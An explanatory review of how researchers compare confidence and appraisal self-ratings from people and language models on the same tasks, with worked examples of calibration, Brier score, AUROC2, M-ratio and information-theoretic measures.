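# Comparing people's and language models' confidence and appraisal ratings on the same tasks

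## Self-ratings in people and in language models

A self-rating is a person's or model's judgment of their own answer to a question, or of the work of reaching it. Psychologists have asked people for such ratings since the early days of experimental psychology. More recently, computer scientists have started asking for them from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To compare the two, researchers give people and models the same questions and rating scales, then check how similar the patterns in their ratings are.

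### An example and the basic terms

Suppose a person and a language model are asked for the capital of Australia. The person answers Sydney, and the model answers Canberra, which is correct. Both then rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that their answer is right, how much effort they spent, and how able they were to answer. The person gives 8 for confidence, 2 for effort and 7 for ability, and the model gives 9, 1 and 9. These ratings are invented, but Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used the same scales with 12 models in *Beyond Confidence*.

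Naming the capital is the first-order task. The ratings are about the answer, and someone can be good at answering but bad at rating, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the decision "type 1" and the rating of it "type 2". The person in the example failed the first-order task, but that doesn't show that their rating of 8 was bad. If an 8 means 80%, someone who rates honestly and well should be wrong on about one in five of the answers they rate 8, and this could be one of those.

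Neither a single item nor a single overall rating can show whether someone's ratings are any good. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates their memory from 1 to 10 and then takes memory tests. If the rating is too high, the person may dislike giving themselves a low mark, or they may not notice when their memory fails. To tell which, a researcher needs a rating for each of many answers. An 8 also doesn't obviously mean 80%. A 4 on a rating scale has no meaning outside the experiment, unlike a stated probability of 0.7, which anyone can test by checking whether about 70% of such answers are correct.

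All of this is called metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters (2025) define in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* as the human capacity to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes and mental states. Self-ratings are a form of monitoring, which means judging one's own thinking, knowledge or performance. Deciding to look up the capital because one feels unsure is regulation, which psychologists also call metacognitive control.

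The term "metacognition" is used more loosely for language models. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition and noted that many authors use the term for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its own output. Some researchers object to using it for models at all, arguing that a model only reproduces patterns from human writing. Researchers can study the ratings without settling this, because they can test from behaviour alone whether answers a model rates 9 are correct more often than those it rates 6.

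Ratings can also be prospective, given before the answer, or retrospective, given after it. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, give the examples of predicting success and rating confidence in a past choice. The timing changes the information available to the rater. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, showed 26 people six striped patches for a fifth of a second and asked whether they included a target with higher contrast. Each person did this 600 times and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%, sometimes before the patches appeared and sometimes after responding. Ratings given after responding tracked changes in a person's own performance. Ratings given beforehand showed no significant link to those changes, although people who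 were more confident on average did perform better on average.

That result is weaker evidence against prediction than it seems, because the participants made their predictions before seeing the patches and so knew nothing about the particular trial. Someone who has read a trivia question but not yet answered it knows the topic, how obscure the question looks, and whether a name has already come to mind. A prediction made "before answering" can come before or after seeing the question, and a study that compares people with models has to use the same timing for both.

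The last distinction is between confidence and appraisal ratings. A confidence rating is a stated probability or degree of certainty that an answer is or will be correct. An appraisal rating covers another aspect of doing the task, such as how much effort it takes or how pleasant it is. The term comes from cognitive appraisal theory, a branch of emotion research which holds that people evaluate situations along several dimensions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took six dimensions from this theory. Three concern competence (effort, understanding and ability), and three concern feeling (pleasantness, effect on self-esteem and relevance to one's goals).

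The effort item was worded to ask how much effort the model expended rather than how much the task requires, because the second wording would ask about the question's difficulty and leave out the answerer. The ability item likewise concerns the ability to solve this task, not general talent. Researchers can score confidence against whether an answer is right, but they have no answer key for appraisals such as how pleasant a question was. They can still test whether an appraisal rating predicts errors. Unlike higher confidence, higher effort would be expected to go with a greater chance of being wrong.

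### What a language model is and where its confidence can be read

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. They usually then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this last step may be one reason models seldom express doubt, since people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

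Researchers can read a model's confidence in three places, and the most direct is its words. They ask the model how sure it is, and it writes a number or a phrase next to its answer, which is called verbalised confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "my confidence is 0.75".

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If the Australia question is multiple choice, the model computes a probability for each option before it writes anything, perhaps 0.85 for Canberra and 0.12 for Sydney, and the researcher uses the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in which the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability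 of the word "true" as the confidence.

The remaining source of a confidence rating is agreement among repeated answers. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and counts how often each answer appears. If the model answers "Canberra" in 17 of 20 attempts, its confidence in that answer by this measure is 85%.

These readings can differ. A model could answer Canberra twenty times out of twenty and still write that it is 70% sure. Researchers also disagree about which reading is best. Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite evidence that, in models trained with human feedback, stated confidence is better calibrated, meaning that it is closer to the actual share of correct answers. Part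 of the disagreement may arise because distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and being well calibrated are different properties.

Verbalised confidence is the natural choice for comparing models with people, because people also state their ratings when asked. Token probabilities and repeated answers are closer to indirect evidence of confidence in animals, a comparison made by Steyvers and Peters. A rat, for example, can show confidence in a decision by waiting longer for its reward, and an observer infers the confidence from the wait. Verbalised confidence is also more practical, since anyone can ask a model for a rating, while companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. Repeated answers do have a counterpart in a theory of human confidence, though not in how people's confidence is measured. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 2012 that people's sense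 of certainty comes from how consistently the same answer turns up among the candidates they generate in their minds.

### The missing human baseline

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave their 12 models 38 tasks, from naming chemical elements to advanced mathematics and moral judgment. In the main experiment, each model answered first and then rated all seven dimensions, with confidence always last so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted errors at least as well as confidence did. The study included no people, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues list as a limitation. They propose a parallel study in which people and models do the same tasks and rate themselves on the same dimensions.

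The lack of a comparison between people and models on the same items matters because the scales come from research on people. In most of the models, the competence ratings rose and fell together, and so did the ratings of feeling. The authors describe this split as close to what studies of human self-assessment have documented, but those studies used other tasks and questions. The authors also cite Hoch and colleagues (2023), who found that confidence predicted correct answers better than effort did when people solved short logic problems. This may reflect a real difference between people and models, with effort the better predictor in models, or it may come from the tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing people and models on the same items.

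Steyvers and Peters also call for explicit comparisons of how people and models evaluate their own uncertainty, mainly because people increasingly take advice from models and must decide when to trust it. A user who hears "I'm 90% sure" from a colleague has some experience of how reliable such statements are, and may wrongly apply that experience to a model. Liu and colleagues report a more theoretical motive, which is that formal comparisons could help show whether models only imitate the surface of human metacognition.

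### Three meanings of "comparable"

When people and language models give ratings on the same tasks, the two sets of ratings could be comparable in three senses: they could be equally accurate, rise and fall on the same items, or come from the same kind of process. Ratings that are comparable in one sense may not be comparable in the others.

Confidence ratings can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate a rater's correct answers from their errors. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of 13 psychological tasks for models with human reference data, points out that a model can be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, as people are, but still separate the two less well than people do.

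Performance on the first-order task also complicates the comparison. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell the correct ones from the errors, because the correct ones are right only by chance, so Fleming and Lau warn that most measures of sensitivity improve when the task gets easier. Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and models for confidence on the same tasks and found similar sensitivity, but Steyvers and Peters object that the study did not control for how many answers each group got right.

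A person and a model can be equally accurate and equally well calibrated but disagree completely about which answers they are sure of. On a quiz with five questions on sport and five on chemistry, a person might be 100% sure of every sport answer and get all five right, and 40% sure of every chemistry answer and get two right. A model might do the reverse. Both would average 70% confidence and score seven out of ten, with perfect calibration and the same sensitivity. Conversely, a model whose rating is always ten points above the person's agrees perfectly with the person about which questions deserve more confidence, but if both get the same number right, they can't both be well calibrated.

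A related task provides evidence of such a split. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared people and models as judges of written summaries, and found that agreement about the quality of the summaries did not imply agreement about which ones were hard to judge. The judges were rating texts by other people and programs rather than rating themselves, so the result is only a reason to check items separately.

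The question about process is the hardest, because very different processes can produce the same numbers. A person might give the Australia question an 8 because "Sydney" came to mind at once. A model might give it a 9 because questions about capitals are usually easy, a rating anyone could make without knowing who would answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 models on six sets of questions and found a similar pattern on factual questions. The models' confidence mostly followed one shared scale of difficulty, and they failed to predict where they would do better or worse than other models. Such ratings can be fairly accurate, and can match people's ratings item by item, even if the models have little self-knowledge.

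Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the models' ratings come from self-monitoring, but they observe that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, because ratings based on the question alone wouldn't differ in this way. However, a larger model might simply give lower effort ratings to every question. It would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge if a model gave low effort ratings to the particular questions that it can answer and other models can't.

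## How the accuracy of a self-rating is measured

To measure the accuracy of confidence ratings, a researcher needs to know whether each answer was right and what rating it got. Fleming and Lau start from a table that sets confidence against correctness. Researchers use this table to calculate calibration, sensitivity, and efficiency, which is sensitivity corrected for how well the rater did on the questions.

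In a hypothetical example, agents A and B both answer 100 open-ended questions and rate their confidence in each answer as 90% or 60%. Either agent could be a person or a language model.

| | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 90% | 45 | 10 | 66 | 3 |
| Rated 60% | 15 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 88 | 12 |

### Calibration and the Brier score

The simplest measure is overconfidence:

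overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Agent A rated 55 answers at 90% and 45 at 60%, for a mean confidence of 76.5%. A got 60% of the answers right, so A is overconfident by 16.5 percentage points. Agent B had a mean confidence of 80.7% and got 88% right, so B is underconfident by 7.3 points.

Opposite mistakes can cancel in this average. Someone who gives 90% to half their answers and 50% to the rest, and gets 70% right in both halves, has an overconfidence of zero even though both ratings are 20 points off. Calibration error avoids the problem. The researcher takes the gap at each confidence level, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more answers:

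calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − aₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number at confidence level k, pₖ is the stated confidence at that level, and aₖ is the proportion of those answers that were right. A was right on 82% of the answers rated 90% and on only 33% of those rated 60%. The weighted average of the two gaps is 16.5 points, the same as A's overconfidence, because A was too confident at both levels. B's calibration error is 7.3 points, the same as B's underconfidence, because B was underconfident at both levels. With a scale from 0 to 100, the researcher has to group neighbouring ratings first, and the result depends partly on the grouping.

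Good calibration alone doesn't make ratings useful. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) mentions a weather forecaster who reports the average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which days will be wet. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a rater who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the rater is far too confident in the wrong ones.

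The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. Agent A scores 0.218 and Agent B scores 0.099. To see where the difference comes from, a researcher can split the score into three parts, with a standing for the overall proportion correct:

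Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

calibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

The calibration part is a squared version of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the proportion of right answers differs more between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall proportion of right answers and is largest when half are right.

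| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.240 | 0.218 |
| Agent B | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.099 |

B's better score comes mostly from getting more answers right. B is also better calibrated, but A has more than four times B's resolution. Comparing their resolution is unfair to B, because resolution can never exceed uncertainty and B's uncertainty is less than half of A's. When two forecasters predict the same weather, uncertainty is the same for both, so their total scores can be compared fairly. People and models who rate their own answers are predicting different events, because each predicts its own successes. Their total scores therefore depend on both how well they know the subject and how well they judge their own answers.

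### Gamma and AUROC2

Sensitivity measures use only the order of the ratings. For the gamma correlation, a researcher takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same agent. C is the number of pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating, and D is the number in which the wrong one did:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

For Agent A, C is 45 × 30 = 1,350 and D is 15 × 10 = 150, so gamma is 0.8. For Agent B, C is 594 and D is 66, so gamma is also 0.8. Gamma runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when ratings are unrelated to correctness.

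Gamma was long the usual choice in research on human metacognition. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) cites a count in which half of 64 articles from 2000 to 2008 used it. The paper also cites the main objection, that gamma changes with a rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Gamma also leaves out ties, so a rater who uses few confidence levels can get a high gamma from a small part of the data. In A's case, 900 of the 2,400 pairs are ties.

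AUROC2 counts each tie, T, as half a success:

AUROC2 = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

For A this is (1,350 + 450) / 2,400 = 0.75, and for B it is (594 + 198) / 1,056 = 0.75. A randomly chosen right answer from A therefore has a 75% chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen error from A, with ties split evenly. The measure's full name is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher sets a confidence cut-off and calculates the share of right answers above it (the type 2 hit rate) and the share of errors above it (the type 2 false-alarm rate). Moving the cut-off along the scale traces the curve. A and B both gave a rating of 90% to three-quarters of their right answers and a quarter of their errors, so their curves are identical.

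B's score of 0.75 is less certain than A's, however, because B made only 12 errors. If B had given 90% confidence to one more of them, its AUROC2 would have dropped to 0.71, while the same change would have lowered A's only to 0.74. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.84 for A and from 0.62 to 0.88 for B. When a model gets nearly everything right, researchers have very little evidence about whether its confidence is lower on its errors, even if it answers many questions.

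A deeper problem with comparing A and B on AUROC2 is that AUROC2, like most measures of sensitivity, rises when the task gets easier. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) traces this to the share of answers that are guesses. Suppose someone answering two-option questions always knows whether they are guessing, and rates known answers high and guesses low. Their self-knowledge is perfect, but their AUROC2 still depends on how many answers they know. If they know 20% of the answers, they get 60% right and their AUROC2 is 0.67. If they know 80%, they get 90% right and their AUROC2 is 0.94.

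Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, so they matter less there, but accuracy still affects which kinds of errors remain. B may have made mistakes only on misleading questions, where almost anyone would feel sure of the wrong answer. A's 40 errors probably include many on questions where A had no idea, and these are easy to rate low. In that case B would be better at self-monitoring despite the equal scores. The opposite could also be true, and we can't tell which from AUROC2 alone.

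### From d′ to M-ratio

In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) argued that existing measures were inadequate because they changed with first-order performance and with response bias, a preference for one answer over the other. They proposed meta-d′, a measure that builds on d′ ("d-prime"), the standard measure of first-order performance in signal detection theory.

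The theory is about tasks with two possible answers. In one of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean gave to language models, the model read a sentence and had to decide whether the word "the" was missing from it. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence that a word is missing. The evidence is noisy and follows a bell curve, and the curve for sentences with a missing word sits higher on the scale than the curve for intact ones. The agent answers "missing" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

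d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of incomplete sentences that the agent calls incomplete, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls incomplete. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. An agent with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. An agent that says "missing" more readily might have rates of 90% and 35%. It gets fewer sentences right overall, 77.5% against 80%, but its d′ is 1.67, almost the same. The difference lies in where it puts the cut-off:

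c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first agent has a c of 0 and the second has a c of −0.45.

The next step is to estimate meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. An ideal rater would base each rating on the same evidence as the answer, and would feel surer the further that evidence lay from the cut-off. For any given d′, the theory predicts how often such a rater will be confident when right and when wrong. Meta-d′ is the d′ this rater would need to produce the observed ratings. A computer searches for the best-fitting value while holding response bias fixed.

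Suppose that the agent with a d′ of 1.68 is confident in 59% of its right answers and 29% of its errors. An ideal rater with the same d′ who was confident in 59% of right answers would be confident in only about 20% of errors. The ratings are therefore worse than the agent's answers would allow. An ideal rater with a d′ of 1.26 would produce the observed rates, so meta-d′ is 1.26. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

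M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.26 / 1.68 = 0.75

An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings are as good as the first-order performance allows. Fleming and Lau called this property metacognitive efficiency. The ratio can go above 1 if the rater learns something after answering, for instance by noticing a mistake.

Correcting for d′, as M-ratio does, can change which of two models looks better. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task and confidence ratings from 1 to 5. AUROC2 closely followed d′ across the models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio. They chose this pair to show that the two measures can disagree, and within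 a single task the measures mostly agreed. But people and models could easily differ in d′ as much as this pair did.

### How well the measures work in practice

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), the most thorough test of these measures so far, compared 17 of them on six large sets of human data. Five were uncorrected measures: meta-d′, AUROC2, gamma, the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, and the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. Another ten came from correcting each of these five in two ways, by dividing it by the value expected from d′ and by subtracting that value. The last two were estimates from models of how people form confidence. All the data came from two-choice perception tasks, such as deciding whether a display had more X's or O's.

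To test validity, Rahnev lowered the recorded confidence by one point on a few correct trials, raised it by one point on a few incorrect ones, and checked whether each measure fell. All 17 did. In one data set, altering 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. The test is fairly easy to pass, because every measure is some form of association between confidence and correctness. It was more useful for comparing precision. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty, one of the two model-based estimates, was much noisier.

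The measures differed far more in how they depended on task performance. Rahnev compared the same people on easier and harder trials, across which their ability to judge themselves should have stayed about the same. The table gives the average change from hard to easy trials, in standard deviations, and the reliability figures.

| Measure | Change from hard to easy trials | Agreement between halves of the data (100 trials) | Agreement between days (400 trials) |
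|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | +2.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Meta-noise (model-based) | −0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

An effect of more than two standard deviations is very large for psychology. If a person and a model differ in accuracy by as much as the easy and hard trials did, a difference in their AUROC2 may be almost no evidence of a difference in self-monitoring. Dividing by d′ removes most of the problem, but subtracting d′ overcorrects. Meta-d′ is among the measures that rise most with performance, so a researcher has to divide it by d′ before comparing agents of unequal accuracy.

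Rahnev first tested reliability by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered trials. With 100 trials, the two halves agreed well on every measure, but with 50 the average correlation was only 0.42. He then compared the scores of 70 people across six days and found that the corrected measures were unreliable. M-ratio's reliability was only 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.23 with 100. Mean confidence was much more stable, at above 0.86. The uncorrected measures also look more stable than M-ratio, but Rahnev notes that this may be because they partly measure d′, which is itself stable. Low reliability across days matters most to researchers who want to rank individual people. Researchers who compare a group's average with a model can use a noisier measure, since individual errors partly average out.

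Rahnev concluded that M-ratio is still a good default, used alongside other measures. He added two conditions that are hard to meet when testing general knowledge. The first-order task should be fairly easy, with a d′ above 1 (about 69% correct), because dividing by a d′ near zero gives unstable results. The questions should also be equally difficult if possible. When a test mixes easy and hard items, as quizzes nearly always do, raters can get a high M-ratio just by giving high ratings to the easy items.

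### Objections to M-ratio and the alternatives

Guggenmos tested M-ratio on data from 6,912 people and found that it still depended on performance. For each extra unit of d′, M-ratio fell by about 0.08. This effect is small, but it could produce a false difference between groups in large samples, which are easy to collect from models. Some individual values were also implausible. Among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

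A simulation by Guggenmos suggests why this happens. He added a constant level of random noise to simulated raters' confidence reports and varied the difficulty of the task. As performance improved from near chance, M-ratio rose quickly from near zero and then declined slowly, although the raters' self-monitoring had not changed. The theory behind meta-d′ does not separately account for noise that enters between the evidence and the rating. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* presents a model that does, and the model's estimate of the noise was independent of performance. Rahnev's meta-noise measure works on a similar principle, and he expects such measures to replace M-ratio eventually.

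The psychologist Manuel Rausch went further and questioned whether the model behind meta-d′ describes people's confidence. He compared it with nine other models on 13 sets of experimental data, and the meta-d′ model performed unsatisfactorily. This weakens the interpretation of M-ratio as the share of available information that a rater uses. It matters less if M-ratio is used only to adjust for accuracy, which it did fairly well in Rahnev's tests. Measures based on a better model of human confidence are also hard to apply to language models, whose written ratings may not arise in the way the theory assumes.

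Dayan proposed a measure, called meta-I, that needs no theory of how the rater works. It is the amount that a confidence rating reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether the answer is right, measured in bits:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a proportion p, H is −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 bits when p is 0% or 100%. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the rating.

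For Agent A, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits before the observer sees the rating. Afterward, it is 0.68 bits for answers rated 90% and 0.92 bits for answers rated 60%, for an average of 0.79 bits weighted by the number of answers. Meta-I is the difference, 0.18 bits. For Agent B, the uncertainty falls from 0.53 to 0.45 bits, so meta-I is 0.08 bits. B's ratings provide less information partly because an observer could already be fairly sure that B was right.

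Dayan gives two ways of correcting for this. One divides meta-I by the value that an ideal rater with the same d′ would reach, which again requires a two-choice task. The other divides it by the initial uncertainty and works for any task:

meta-I₂ᵣ = meta-I / H(correct)

This gives 0.19 for A and 0.15 for B, so A's ratings remove 19% of the uncertainty and B's remove 15%. B made only 12 errors, so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

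These measures have weaknesses too. A rater whose confidence is reliably lower for right answers than for wrong ones also gets a high meta-I, because the ratings are informative once an observer knows to reverse them. Small samples inflate the estimate. Ratings on a finer scale can carry more information, which Dayan counts as an advantage, but people and models then need to use the same scale. Dividing by the initial uncertainty corrects only for the number of errors, not for how hard they are to notice. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applied the approach to a task in which people match faces. Rahnev's 17 measures did not include it, and Knecht, Franz and Meyen set out to run the same tests on it in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*.

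### Open-ended questions and scoring errors

Most questions that people ask chatbots have more than two possible answers, so M-ratio, the standard correction for accuracy, can't be used on them. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gave four small language models 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second collection, each at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. He measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in the answer. An earlier version of the paper compared the models by M-ratio, but he withdrew those results in the July 2026 revision for this reason.

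An open-ended question has no "signal" and "no signal" version, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′. A researcher can instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence level as the response. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Agents A and B both gave 90% confidence to 75% of their right answers and 25% of their errors, so this method gives both a d′ of 1.35, although one got 60 questions right and the other 88. This d′ therefore can't correct for first-order performance, which is its purpose in the ratio.

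The M-ratios in Cacioli's data differed a little between models. He found that these differences closely followed whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.95), so they did not measure efficiency. Servajean and Servajean are slightly more permissive. They say that answers can in practice be relabelled as correct or incorrect, but that doing so may break the assumptions behind meta-d′. The literature still includes M-ratios from open-ended questions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), for example, builds on an analysis of trivia answers that reported large differences in M-ratio between subject areas.

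Cacioli replaced M-ratio with meta-I₂ᵣ and subtracted the amount of information that appeared when he shuffled the ratings at random. The values on the trivia questions ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, and the four models ranked in the same order as they did on AUROC2.

The same revision also corrected a mistake in how answers were scored. The original program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or was spelled very similarly, so it could reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the listed answer was "Canberra". Cacioli compared the program's scores with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Accepting any answer that contained a listed answer raised the models' measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points.

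The earlier version reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. With the corrected scores, this relationship weakened from a perfect rank correlation of −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and disappeared on the other set. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence. Mistral fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The new program still wrongly rejects some answers. Of those it rejects, 18.4% are correct, and this rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

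Such errors affect every measure of self-rating, because all depend on knowing which answers are right. Suppose a program marks a third of Agent A's right answers wrong, regardless of their rating. A now seems to have 40 right answers, its overconfidence rises from 16.5 to 36.5 points, and its AUROC2 falls from 0.75 to 0.67. If the program instead marks wrong only the 15 right answers that A rated 60%, AUROC2 rises to 0.91. Mistral's AUROC2 fell from 0.86 to 0.79 once Cacioli corrected the scores, which fits the second pattern.

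Scoring typed answers with a program is especially risky when comparing people with models. People often type a word or two where a model writes a whole sentence, so a strict program could mark the model's correct answers wrong and make a well-calibrated model look overconfident next to a person who knows just as much. People's spelling mistakes could bias the comparison the other way. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, but unless they have only two options, they don't meet the conditions for M-ratio either.

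Appraisal ratings such as effort aren't estimates of the chance of being right, so calibration error and the Brier score don't apply to them. Researchers can still use AUROC2 if they reverse the effort scale so that low effort counts as a sign of a right answer.

| Task and rating | Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any task, confidence as a percentage | Is the rater too sure or not sure enough? | Overconfidence and calibration error | Good calibration can go with useless ratings |
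| Any task, confidence as a percentage | How good are the ratings overall? | Brier score, split into its three parts | The total depends heavily on accuracy |
| Open-ended or multiple-choice, similar accuracy | Do ratings separate right answers from errors? | AUROC2 | Imprecise when there are few errors |
| Open-ended or multiple-choice, unequal accuracy | The same, allowing for accuracy | Meta-I₂ᵣ, reported with AUROC2 and accuracy | No correction for errors that are harder to notice |
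| Two-choice, unequal accuracy | The same, allowing for accuracy | M-ratio, with a model-based measure as a check | Unstable when d′ is low, inflated by mixed difficulty |
| Any task, effort or another appraisal | Does the rating predict errors? | AUROC2, with the scale reversed where necessary | Affected by accuracy in the same way as for confidence |

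## What people's confidence is based on and how accurate it is

Koriat and Maayan (2005) describe a view that has gained ground, in which people infer their chance of being right from clues. For example, a person may be 80% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the name came to mind quickly. Early researchers assumed instead that people can sense how strong a memory is, and took confidence ratings more or less at face value. On the newer view, confidence is only as accurate as the clues behind it, and two raters can reach the same rating from different clues.

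### Three kinds of cue

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on learning word pairs. A participant studies a pair such as "cow–milk" and then estimates the chance of recalling "milk" when shown only "cow". Psychologists call this estimate a judgment of learning. It is prospective, but the participant has already seen the item.

In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) sorted the cues people use to judge their learning into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the item that make it look easy or hard. For example, the word pair "cow–milk" looks easier than "citizen–fox". Extrinsic cues are conditions of learning, such as how often or how long someone has studied a pair. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience with the item, such as how easily the second word comes to mind.

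The same scheme applies to a quiz question about the capital of Australia. The country's fame is an intrinsic cue, and the hour the person has just spent revising capitals is an extrinsic one. The speed with which "Sydney" came to mind is a mnemonic cue. Anyone who reads the question has the intrinsic cues, but only the person trying to answer it has the mnemonic ones.

Koriat's first experiment compared an intrinsic cue with an extrinsic one. He asked 30 people to estimate how many people out of 100 would remember each of 100 Hebrew word pairs. The average estimates ranged from 22 for "citizen–fox" to 99 for "cow–milk", and he used them to divide the pairs into easy and hard. Another 32 students then studied 50 pairs for five seconds each, gave a judgment of learning after each pair, and took a test. Half repeated the procedure with the same list and half with a new one.

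| | Gain in actual recall | Gain in predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs compared with hard pairs | 29 points | 35 points |
| Second round with the same list compared with the first | 30 points | 16 points |

If people could sense how strong a memory is, anything that strengthened it should raise their predictions about as much as it raised recall. The students' predictions changed slightly more than recall did with difficulty, but only about half as much with repetition. Their underconfidence therefore grew from 5 to 18 points in the second round, even though they had more experience of their own performance by then.

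These students also got better at telling which pairs they would remember. Gamma, which compares the ratings of remembered and forgotten pairs, rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Koriat attributes this to the students relying less on how hard a pair looked and more on their experience with it. Consistent with this, their predictions became less closely tied to the other group's difficulty estimates. But the students who got a new list improved nearly as much, from 0.59 to 0.65, without relying less on apparent difficulty, so much of the improvement probably came from general practice with the task.

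Koriat describes a 1997 study by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan that compared the effects of an intrinsic cue, whether the items in a pair were related, and an extrinsic one, how much the pair was studied. Participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but on the later test they remembered the unrelated pairs better. It is less certain that people discount extrinsic cues in general. *How many dimensions underlie judgments of learning and recall?* varied intrinsic and extrinsic cues separately, and its results went against the idea that the two kinds affect predictions differently.

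### Whether people can observe their own thinking

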